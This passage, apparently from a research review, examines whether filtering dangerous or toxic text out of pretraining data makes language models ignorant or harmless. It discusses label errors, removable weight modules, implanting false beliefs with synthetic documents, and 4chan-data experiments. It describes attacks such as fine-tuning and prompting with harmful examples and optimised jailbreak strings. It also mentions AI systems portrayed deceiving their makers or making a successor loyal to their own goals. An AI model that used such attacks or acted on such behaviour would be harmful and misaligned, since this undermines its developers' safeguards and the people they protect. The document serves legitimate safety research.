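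Someone has to label the tokens first, and a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. To make the reference labels, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to become active on one sort of content. They identified 600 medical features and counted a token as medical if at least two of these were unusually active, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule covers phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which only the last word is medical by itself. They then used these labels to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run, and ran it over the pretraining data.

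Across many thresholds, token filters did less damage to biology than document filters for the same damage to medicine. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical examinations after either kind of filtering. Token filtering made correct answers to open-ended medical questions at least ten times rarer, while document filtering had a smaller effect.

Rathi and Radford summarise the loss of ability as a compute slowdown. They take a filtered model's loss on medical text and work out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

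compute slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

With token removal, the largest models predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation, a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

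The large gap between the 7,000-fold and 30-fold slowdowns may reflect only a moderate difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so computation rises with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown then corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with some 21 million parameters, and a 30-fold slowdown to one about 5.5 times smaller. Rathi and Radford say their models cover two orders of magnitude in computation, so the 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation beyond their smallest unfiltered model, and its exact size deserves little weight. The figure also doesn't measure the computation needed to restore the knowledge, since someone who fine-tunes the model on medical text starts with a model that has already learned English.

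### What mistakes in the labels cost

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, they made the labels worse on purpose, by switching a random share of them from medical to non-medical or the reverse, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. If the classifier's accuracy is a and they switch a share s of its labels, the new error rate is

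1 − a(1 − s) − s(1 − a)

because a label is now right if it was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and changed. With a = 0.89 and s = 0.10, the error rate rises from 11% to 18.8%.

Even small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective. The compute slowdown followed a power law, in which each doubling of the error rate divides the slowdown by the same factor. Going from 11% to 22% errors would shrink the slowdown by the same proportion as going from 22% to 44%, although in practice the curve flattened at high error rates. A few extra mistakes therefore weaken a filter more when its classifier is accurate than when it is inaccurate.

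Developers can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold until it catches nearly all of the medical text, along with a great deal of harmless text. Suppose it removes 99% of the medical tokens and half of the others. A large model can still learn ordinary English from the remaining half, but it has very little medical text to learn from. Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filters came closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low non-medical loss as their models grew. Because such filters also weaken a model generally, this approach suits developers with plenty of computation and text to spare.

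Token classifiers also worked well when trained on crude labels. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, the resulting filters were only slightly worse, though the gap widened with scale. In another test, they trained large classifiers on labels from small, weak ones. The large token classifier became more accurate than its teacher, while the large document classifier became less accurate than its teacher. A token classifier sees many examples of each word in different contexts, which may help it average out errors in the labels.

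None of these experiments varies recall alone. Switching labels at random adds both misses and false positives, and lowering a threshold reduces one but increases the other. A cleaner experiment would put back 0.1%, then 1%, then 10% of the text that a filter had removed and change nothing else. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues did this, and the models that Rathi and Radford trained on switched labels were less than a tenth the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. None of the three studies therefore measures how many misses a large model can tolerate.

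At 6.9 billion parameters, the closest comparison is between EleutherAI's weak and extra weak filters. With the same filter in both phases, raising the classifier's threshold from about 1% to 50% let in documents it had rated doubtful but probably harmless. The extra weak filter achieved about two thirds of the weak filter's effect on both biology tests (a drop of 5.0 points against 7.7 on multiple choice, and 7.0 against 10.6 on completion). The clearly dangerous documents seem to have mattered most, but the doubtful ones also had an effect. Given the sampling error, the true fraction could be well above or below two thirds.

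A rough calculation suggests that filtering may have worked despite a large number of misses. The extra weak filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million. If about that many were truly unwanted, and the keyword list caught 98% of them, then some 77,000 stayed in the strongly filtered data. The model trained on that data still scored at chance on the completion test. Both estimates are uncertain, especially the 98% recall, which might be lower on web pages than on scientific papers. If it was lower, even more unwanted documents stayed in the data without raising the model's score above chance.

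Which documents a filter misses probably matters a great deal. A document that gets past the keyword list contains fewer than two of 6,178 technical terms, so it is unlikely to explain how a virus changes its host. Randomly switched labels are as likely to let through the most informative passage as the least. This may be one reason random errors did so much damage in Rathi and Radford's experiment, although Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical text, which is a more sensitive test than multiple-choice questions. However, a keyword list would miss a detailed explanation in plain words or in another language.

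### Putting the knowledge in removable weights

Filtering makes each labelling mistake permanent, because the model learns from a missed document as it does from any other. Shilov and colleagues tried to make mistakes less harmful by having the model store what it learns from dangerous text in parameters that the developer can delete after training. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves some of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on a document labelled as dangerous, the algorithm updates only those parameters.

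Suppose a virology paper is mislabelled as harmless, so training on it can change all of the parameters. The reserved parameters already hold a good deal of virology from the correctly labelled papers, which helps the model predict this one. With the loss used in pretraining, the push to raise the score of the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the reserved parameters have raised p from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and training does much less to store the fact in the rest of the network. The mislabelled paper may also add to the reserved parameters, since its content resembles what they already hold.

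Shilov and colleagues tested Selective Gradient Masking by using it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with a weak filter that removed only articles classified as biology, and a strict one that also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The strict filter catches biology in neighbouring articles, but the model then misses much of what it would have learned from them. At any given loss on general knowledge, or on subjects close to biology, Selective Gradient Masking left the model with a higher loss on biology than filtering did. It also gave a better trade-off than filtering when the labels contained errors.

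This supports the explanation above, but the measure was again loss on text, which does not show which biology questions the model can no longer answer.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) describes a related method, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), which the company developed with AE Studio. GRAM has more to do with flexibility than with labelling errors. It adds neurons to every layer of the network and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology module changes. Deleting the module afterwards removes what that module learned.

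The main experiment used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-known programming language. Each can be on or off, so one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Filtering would require 16 training runs to produce the same range. With the modules, a developer could give a vetted laboratory the version with virology and everyone else the version without it. False positives would also do less harm than under filtering, because the laboratory's version would keep what it learned from harmless text that ended up in the virology module.

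Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and it did not hurt general performance. Anthropic repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM matched filtering at every size. The gap between having a module on and off widened as the models grew, which agrees with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale.

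Anthropic calls these results preliminary. It had not used GRAM in any of its Claude models, and it measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed practical tasks. Neither GRAM nor filtering solves the problem of knowledge that belongs to two subjects. For example, a technique for growing cells may be useful for making both a vaccine and a weapon. A model that knows the technique for vaccine work will also know it for weapons work, wherever in the network it is stored.

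## Does teaching a model false facts add to its ignorance?

Someone can try to restore the information missing from a filtered model by fine-tuning it on the papers that were removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching their filtered models false facts, such as false facts about a virus, would make this harder, because a model might have to unlearn them before it could learn the true ones. This mostly failed to protect the models better than filtering alone.

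### Where the idea came from

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, by Wang, Griffin and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes synthetic document training. Researchers choose a statement and have a language model write many documents that take it for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then train another model to predict these documents token by token, as in pretraining. Researchers in this field say that a model "believes" a statement if it consistently behaves as though the statement were true. By that standard, the Anthropic team's models came to believe all but the most implausible statements.

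One use the Anthropic team proposed was to overwrite dangerous knowledge with incorrect knowledge, which they demonstrated on a small scale. O'Brien and colleagues extended the idea to a whole field of biology. The Anthropic team wanted to replace things a model had already learned, whereas the filter had kept most of the dangerous biology out of O'Brien's models from the beginning.

### Two corrupted versions of the same papers

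The researchers started with the 24,453 papers behind WMDP-Bio, which they had already used to build their filter. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in two ways.

The "weak" version was meant to look right to anyone but an expert. Claude changed only material at college level or above, replacing numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms, genes and chemicals with plausible but incorrect ones, and occasionally making up a word.

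The "strong" version kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the information about it with vocabulary from high-school lessons on the parts of a cell. The researchers asked for a "somewhat nonsensical" result, and their sample passage calls the anthrax bacterium a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus".

O'Brien and colleagues report mixing each version into the annealing phase of a strongly filtered model. Two passes over the original papers come to 305 million tokens, so a rewritten version of similar length would hold about 150 million, or 0.3% of the annealing data. But in their online collection of the models, they list the corruption as a post-training step. The timing could matter, because 150 million tokens of false biology may have more effect if the model trains on them alone at the end than if they are mixed with 50 billion others.

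### What the false biology did

The researchers gave the models the proxy-knowledge tests, first without attacks and then under several. Some attacks changed only the prompt, for instance by adding 16 solved questions, and another directly altered the model's internal activity. In the most demanding attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on the original, accurate papers.

The corrupted papers helped in one case. During fine-tuning, scores on the multiple-choice questions rose slightly more slowly than with filtering alone. This delay would not hinder an attacker much, because the whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and slowing it by a tenth would add less than two hours. The papers gave no such benefit on the completion version of the test, in which the model never sees the choices.

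Elsewhere the false biology did not help, and it often backfired. Models trained on it tended to score higher on questions about real biology than the model whose training data had only been filtered. O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence for adding the false documents.

Fine-tuning attacks on these models were more stable and slightly more successful when the researchers started with very small training steps and gradually enlarged them. Without that adjustment, they might have overestimated how much protection the false biology gave.

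The scores also had little room to fall. The strongly filtered model was already at chance on the completion test and only about ten points above chance on multiple choice.

These tests only measure whether a model knows the right answer, so a false belief might not show up in the scores. Suppose a model has learned a made-up name for a protein, and a question offers the true name along with the names of three other real proteins. The made-up name isn't on the list, so the model has to choose one of the four, and it could easily choose the true one if that is the closest match.

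### Did biology text help the models guess?

O'Brien and colleagues were surprised by the higher scores, since incorrect biology should not teach a model correct biology. They suspect that the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit shortcuts in the tests. For example, a model might learn that some words usually appear in discussions of viruses and others in discussions of plants. It could then reject a plant enzyme as the answer to a virology question without knowing anything else about the virus.

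Some of the researchers' other results count against a simple version of this explanation. They had already dropped the questions with known shortcuts, and extra practice with the multiple-choice format had raised a filtered model's score only slightly. Comparing the choices also cannot explain any gain on the completion test. Word association still could, because a model that links the terms in a question with those in the right answer will give that answer a higher probability.

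Two models trained without false biology can also be roughly compared. One used the strong filter throughout, and the other used the weak filter in the annealing phase, which readmitted flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. If any text that resembled biology helped on the test, the second model should have done better. It scored 1.4 points lower on multiple choice and 2.3 points higher on completion, and sampling error could account for both differences. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because many of the readmitted documents may have had little to do with virology, while the rewritten papers were almost entirely about it.

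### Did the models learn a false biology, or only scattered errors?

The researchers also suspect that they never implanted any coherent false beliefs, because Claude rewrote the papers one at a time, with no shared record of what was supposed to be false. So the same bacterium could be cone-shaped in one paper and square in the next.

An ideal model, as described earlier, gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. Suppose 20 corrupted papers mention the shape of a bacterium. If they all give the same false shape, an attacker needs 21 accurate papers to make the truth the most probable answer. If they give 20 different false shapes, each has a probability of only 5%, and two accurate papers are enough. Real models do more than count, but scattered errors should still be much easier to displace than a consistent one.

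Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how to implant lasting false beliefs in a model. For each of 24 false claims, they started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true, including its background and consequences. From this they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the mixture. They usually trained each model on only one claim.

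The models could apply most of these false beliefs, not just repeat them. One model, taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, used the wrong temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven. The beliefs weakened only slightly when the researchers told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. The models also kept most of the beliefs through four rounds of argument with another language model.

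Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law (instead of an inverse square law) used the false law to solve physics problems, but it found the error when the researchers asked it to look for one in a passage stating that law. The probability the original model assigned to a claim predicted fairly well how successfully the claim was taught, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures (r² near 0.6).

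Slocum and colleagues then varied the documents to find out which features mattered. Belief became much stronger when the documents agreed with the description of the false world and stated the claim directly. Making the documents more realistic strengthened it far less, and citing well-known people and institutions made no difference. Greater variety among the documents hardly affected the answers to direct questions, but it made the models much more likely to use the claim in indirect reasoning.

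By these standards, the weakly corrupted biology papers were poorly suited to teaching false facts, because their inconsistency mattered much more than their realism. The strongly corrupted papers had the additional problem of contradicting what a filtered model still knows. Such a model retains some school biology, which a passage about a mitochondrial virus contradicts much as the false law of gravity contradicts school physics.

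There may also have been too little text for the number of facts. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, belief in a false claim typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At that rate, 150 million tokens would be enough for 30 to 150 false claims, while WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions. Teaching a separate false answer to every question would take about 1.3 to 6.4 billion tokens, or 3% to 13% of the annealing phase. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate the full 40,000 documents for one claim. Generating that many for every question would cost about $100,000, so money would not be the main difficulty.

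These figures are only a rough guide, because Slocum and colleagues used a model ten times as large and related claims could share documents. A filtered model might also be easier to mislead, since it was trained on few documents that contradict the falsehood. If so, the failure of the biology experiment looks even more like a problem with the documents.

### Did some true biology survive the rewriting?

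O'Brien and colleagues note that false biology, "if done correctly", cannot teach correct facts. But they do not report checking how thoroughly Claude had corrupted the papers, so the rewritten versions may have restored some of the information the filter had removed, though this is an inference.

Oversights are the simplest way for this to happen. If each paper contained 50 advanced statements and Claude left 1% of them intact, the corpus would contain about 12,000 true statements from the papers that the filter was designed to remove. Even the researchers' sample of strong corruption includes the true statement that a laboratory can identify the organism by polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA.

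A model could still learn from a paper with no true statements. The paper's vocabulary shows which subjects belong together, and its structure shows what kinds of experiments biologists do and how they order their results. The strong filter had removed every document with two or more of the technical terms on its list, so a model trained on the remainder had almost never seen two of those terms together. The corrupted papers could have shown it such combinations. When the model later trained on accurate papers, it would have had fewer new words to learn and could have used more of that training to learn the facts. This would be consistent with the lack of any delay on the completion test.

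### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Both corrupted models are public, so outsiders can test part of this without training anything. They could show the models the answer choices without the questions. If the corrupted models guess better than the filtered one, they have probably learned to exploit shortcuts in the choices. If they do better only when they can see the questions, such shortcuts don't explain their advantage.

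Testing whether familiarity with biology is enough to explain the gains would take new training runs. One filtered model could train on 150 million tokens of harmless biology, and another on the corrupted papers with their words shuffled, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys nearly all the statements. If both gained as much as the models trained on the corrupted papers, the vocabulary would be enough to explain the gains.

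Researchers could find the paper behind each test question and have experts check whether the rewritten version still contains the correct answer. If the model improved only on questions whose answers remained, that would suggest it learned from facts the rewriting failed to corrupt.

To make the false facts coherent, a team could write a single false encyclopaedia of virology and have a model rewrite every paper to agree with it, using the same number of tokens as before. The test would also have to include the planted answer among the choices, as some of the tests by Slocum and colleagues did. A model that had absorbed the false encyclopaedia would pick that answer and could score well below the 25% expected from guessing. The team could then fine-tune this model on accurate papers and see whether it relearns more slowly than a model with scattered errors. Ideally, these would be papers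 the team had not corrupted, because O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with the originals of the papers they had corrupted, and a defence might work only against the documents it was built from.

### Willing but incompetent answers

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version of the idea on harmful requests in general. They used two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from Maini and colleagues, one of which had been trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Claude rewrote a set of harmful answers to keep their helpful tone but give thoroughly wrong information. A model trained on these answers would comply with a dangerous request, but its instructions would not work.

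The researchers tested the models on 250 other harmful requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded each response on whether it refused and how correct and specific it was. In the table, a higher score means more harmful help.

| Attack | Unfiltered model | After incompetent answers | Filtered model | After incompetent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
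| Automatically optimised prompt | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Altered internal activity | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning a small added set | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The training helped in only one case, when an attacker put examples of harmful answers in the unfiltered model's prompt. In most other cases the score rose. It rose most where a model had previously given almost no harmful help, presumably because training on willing answers had taught it to stop refusing. After the training, fine-tuning on 3,900 genuine harmful answers worked about as well as before.

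The scores may exaggerate how useful the answers were. If the grader gave equal weight to correctness and detail, a very specific but completely wrong answer would still get half marks. The researchers had also told Claude to make the errors hard to notice, and errors that could fool a criminal might fool GPT-4o too. So the rise from 0.00 to 0.27 doesn't mean the model had become 27% as helpful as an expert, but the model had stopped refusing some harmful requests, which is a poor outcome for a developer who wants to claim that it is harmless.

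This experiment has much the same weakness as the biology experiment. Claude corrupted each answer separately, and the answers covered many kinds of harm, so a model had no consistent false account of any one subject to learn. Some of the behaviour, such as writing an insult or a threatening message, also doesn't depend on getting any facts right, so false facts cannot make a model incompetent at it.

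### How far the failure generalises

Later work suggests that synthetic documents can work during pretraining or soon afterwards. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists several studies in which researchers mixed such documents into pretraining or midtraining to give models particular values. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes adding a stage before alignment fine-tuning in which models train on documents about their intended behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. In another post, Anthropic reports that, together with two other kinds of training, synthetic documents in line with its constitution, a statement of how its Claude models should behave, helped reduce misbehaviour in unfamiliar test scenarios.

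These results make it unlikely that timing alone explains why O'Brien and colleagues failed. But the results concern values rather than facts about viruses, and documents about one constitution are presumably much more consistent with one another than thousands of separately corrupted papers.

Implanting beliefs through the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, seems less promising. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to adopt whatever facts appear there. The training took only 200 to 500 documents per fact and worked better than simply prompting the original model. However, the model gave up these beliefs more readily under repeated challenge than 25 comparison models that were each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The method would also give an open-weight model no protection, because anyone who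 runs the model can rewrite the prompt.

The negative result therefore covers a fairly narrow method. Papers were rewritten one by one and added to the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose data had already been filtered, which did not reliably make the model more ignorant or harder to retrain. The researchers tried two styles of corruption on one subject, and their tests could not detect false beliefs directly. Teaching the model a consistent false account of biology might work better.

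The positive results don't establish that teaching a model false facts would add to its ignorance. Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated factual claims, and they acknowledge that many safety applications may require larger systems of connected beliefs. A false virology would be such a system. They also focused on how deep and general the implanted beliefs were, and did not study whether an attacker could extract the true facts. A model may keep asserting a false claim through four rounds of debate but stop after a few hundred steps of training on accurate papers.

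Successfully teaching a model false facts would have a drawback that filtering avoids. A vaccine researcher who consults a filtered model may get a vague or mistaken answer, but can give the model a paper to read. A model that had thoroughly learned false biology would give the same researcher a consistent wrong answer. It might also defend that answer, since the models that Slocum and colleagues trained often tried to persuade their opponents, citing supporting details from the invented world.

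## Why does removing toxic and harmful text not reliably make a model harmless?

O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter cut their model's above-chance score on WMDP-Bio by about half. Filtering out toxic text has had less consistent results. The filtered models usually behave better in ordinary use, but some are easier to push into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found an early sign of this by continuing to pretrain finished models on non-toxic text. Afterwards the models wrote less toxic text when they had no prompt, but prompts could still lead them to produce it. These models had already trained on toxic text, so the experiment didn't show what would happen if a model saw hardly any.

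### Adding 4chan to clean data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters from scratch. Their clean text came from C4, a collection of web pages from which most toxic material had already been removed. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse, in shares of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. Every model got the same 20 billion or so tokens of clean text, so none could do worse because it had seen less of it.

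They suspected that toxic text would change how a model represents toxicity. A model turns what it has read into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Some properties of the text correspond roughly to directions in this space, so that the more abusive a text is, the further its point lies in the "toxic" direction. A model keeps track of more properties than it has dimensions, which means that the directions cannot all be at right angles. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a property i as its largest overlap with any other property j:

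E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i

Each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it matches another direction or its exact opposite. Suppose a developer makes a model less toxic by moving the point one unit back along the toxic direction. If another direction overlaps with the toxic one by 0.8, the point also moves 0.8 units along that other direction, and the model may get worse at something unrelated to toxicity.

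A toy network had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, so some of them had to overlap. With N patterns and M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), or 0.43 here. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones. As the researchers added examples of the rare patterns, their entanglement fell towards that of the others, around 0.8.

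The larger models showed a similar but modest change. The researchers trained linear classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a component that carries information from one part of a text to another. Average accuracy was about 0.9 points higher in the model with 25% toxic data than in the clean one. The most accurate heads improved most noticeably, and a developer would use these to correct the model.

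### Easier to correct, at a price

Before any correction, models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output. Li and colleagues then tried several remedies. They prompted the models to write respectfully, and they used steering, which shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. They also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of post-training in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

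The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic data. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each remedy reduced general ability.

| Remedy | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% toxic | RTP: clean | RTP: 10% toxic | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% toxic |
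|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

With every remedy, the model trained on 4chan ended up less toxic than the clean-trained model. The strong steering result is less impressive given the loss of 3.23, which means that the model's typical probability for the right token fell from 7.3% to 4.0%. It is fairer to compare the two models at similar loss. Medium steering of the toxic-trained model gives about the same loss as strong steering of the clean one (2.85 against 2.88), and at those settings the toxic-trained model is much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but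 slightly worse on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing, since the toxic-trained model was far less toxic on both tests at almost the same loss. With fine-tuning on good answers alone, the toxic-trained model was better by only about 2 points.

With steering, the model's output was least toxic when toxic data made up 10% of the training data. Toxicity rose at larger shares but stayed below the clean model's. The researchers chose the 10% model because it did best on these tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well it works. 4chan posts contain slang, argument and conversation as well as abuse, so a comparison with posts from a politer forum would help show whether the toxicity itself made the difference.

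It is less clear that training on toxic data helps a model resist deliberate attack. Li and colleagues ran an automated attack on 200 harmful requests, searching for a string of characters that would make the model comply with each one. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests to the clean model and 82% to the toxic-trained one. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The toxic-trained model's 7.5-point advantage could be chance, since the sampling error of the difference is about 5 points.

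### Removing, rewriting and labelling harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used models with 1.7 billion parameters and a broader definition of harm, which included fraud and hacking. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 with two classifiers and kept the higher score, to miss as little harmful text as possible. They trained one model on the unaltered data and another only on documents that scored 0. They then built up the safe data in stages.

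Documents with scores of 1 to 3 were rewritten. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching in 1920 became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture and the racism behind it to a child. The worst documents, with scores of 4 and 5, became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. Finally, the researchers had a language model turn these refusals into what they called moral education, articles about why such behaviour is wrong.

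After safety fine-tuning, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them again on harmless grade-school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model then complied with, apparently with one attempt per request.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
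| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model 5 points worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. A 5-point difference is weak evidence for this claim, especially if each figure comes from a single training run. But filtering clearly did not help, and the large improvement came from the text they added. None of the five models was trained on the unaltered data plus the refusals and moral education, so it is unclear whether removing the original unsafe text contributed to that improvement.

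The researchers trained their best model on unsafe documents with a special marker scattered through each one, at 5% of its positions, so that the model learned to predict the marker near harmful text. When the model writes an answer, SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker. Together with the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, this lowered the attack success rate to about 8%. Introducing the marker only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%. Allen-Zhu and Li's models similarly used a special token to distinguish useful biographies from junk.

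The timing of these changes also matters. In a follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), models that generated text in the usual way were safest if the changes began partway through pretraining. With SafeBeam, the changes worked best from the start. Some early training on unaltered web text therefore seems to do no harm, at least when the model doesn't depend on recognising the marker.

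Rewriting can also reduce toxicity without refusals or markers. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that rewrites toxic passages before training and makes the resulting models substantially less toxic. The models wrote slightly worse, and strong rewriting could weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity. But unlike filtering, rewriting still lets the model learn something about the subjects of the toxic passages.

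### Examples of bad behaviour in the prompt

The two chat models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked (see the previous section) came from this project. Without an attack, the filtered model gave almost no harmful help and the unfiltered one gave a little. When the prompt contained examples of harmful answers, the filtered model became clearly more harmful than the unfiltered one.

The filter didn't protect the model from fine-tuning on harmful answers either, which left the filtered and unfiltered models about equally harmful. The researchers describe the filtered models as slightly more resistant on average, but that average includes versions with additional defences, one of which, circuit breaking, worked well. They also warn that large models may not behave the same way.

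The biology filtering held up better against examples in the prompt. Given 16 solved questions, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model. This makes sense because solved biology questions don't contain the answer to the next one. Example answers to harmful requests, however, show a model how it is supposed to respond, which is all it needs if it already has the knowledge to answer.

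### Why facts and tendencies may differ

O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative explanation along these lines. Some harmful tasks require precise knowledge. Suppose a laboratory procedure depends on ten choices, each with four plausible options, only one of which works. Someone guessing at random would get all ten right about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). Insulting someone doesn't require such precise knowledge, because most of the countless ways to do it work.

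Precise knowledge also tends to come from a few documents, so if a filter removes nearly all of them, the model has nowhere else to learn the facts. But a propensity can have many sources. Novels contain insults and threats, and every helpful dialogue trains a model to go along with requests. Li and colleagues' clean model, for example, scored 41.4 for toxicity on ToxiGen even though its training text contained very little abuse.

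Removing toxic text can also make a model's behavior harder to control. A developer who trains a model not to insult people relies on its ability to tell an insult from a blunt but fair remark, and the model needs examples to learn the difference. According to Li and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues had already found that filtering out toxic text makes models worse at identifying it. Removing dangerous facts doesn't raise the same problem, because a model cannot reveal a procedure it never learned, even if it fails to notice that the request is dangerous.

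Some evidence supports the claim that models need negative examples, but those examples may not have to be toxic text such as 4chan posts. Maini and colleagues trained models on refusals and moral education, and these models learned about harmful behaviour from text that was not itself harmful.

Some precise facts are also hard to filter out. Warnings about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix appear in safety leaflets, on product labels and in parenting forums, so a filter could hardly keep that information from a model. Whether filtering works may depend less on whether the target is a fact or a tendency than on how many documents a model could learn it from and how easy those documents are to recognise.

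### Skills that need both

Many harmful skills require both knowledge and willingness. To write a message that tricks a pensioner into giving away a password, a model needs some knowledge of how banks write to their customers, which it can learn from any bank's website. It also needs the ability to write persuasively, which developers want it to have, and a willingness to deceive. Removing every manual for swindlers from the training data would therefore probably change little. Exploiting an obscure flaw in one piece of software is closer to the biology case, since a model trained without the relevant documents may be willing but unable to help.

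A developer could also filter out the knowledge and then train the model to refuse questions about it. If a model can control only what it has seen, filtering should make the refusals worse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their medically filtered models to refuse medical questions. Models filtered by removing individual tokens were easier to train to refuse than unfiltered ones, while models filtered by removing whole documents were harder. Filtering made the models only marginally worse at recognising medical text, and the difference was smaller in larger models.

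Rathi and Radford point out that a model trained on data filtered to remove medical text can recognize such text just by separating words it has seen from words it hasn't. This shortcut doesn't work for toxic text, which consists mostly of ordinary words that the model has seen in harmless contexts. This may also explain the poor result for document filtering, which leaves scattered medical passages in other documents and so makes familiar and unfamiliar text harder to tell apart.

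### Text about how AI systems behave

Chen and colleagues had suggested that removing papers on deception and sabotage by AI might make models less inclined to behave that way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of this idea and found that changing the training data did change a behavioural tendency. They noted that much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive or turn against their makers. A model that learns to play an "AI assistant" might base its behaviour on these descriptions.

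The experiment used 6.9-billion-parameter models, with the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as the baseline. For the filtered model, filtering with a word list removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. This excluded 9.30% of pretraining documents and 7.88% of annealing documents. Two other models trained on all the original data plus machine-written stories, articles and papers, which made up about 1% of their tokens. One set of these documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other showed them behaving well.

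The researchers then tested the models on 4,174 imagined situations, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable action. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like 2,671 of these. The researchers based the other 1,503 on textbooks and held them back to see whether the effects carried over. The table gives the share of unacceptable choices before post-training.

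| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
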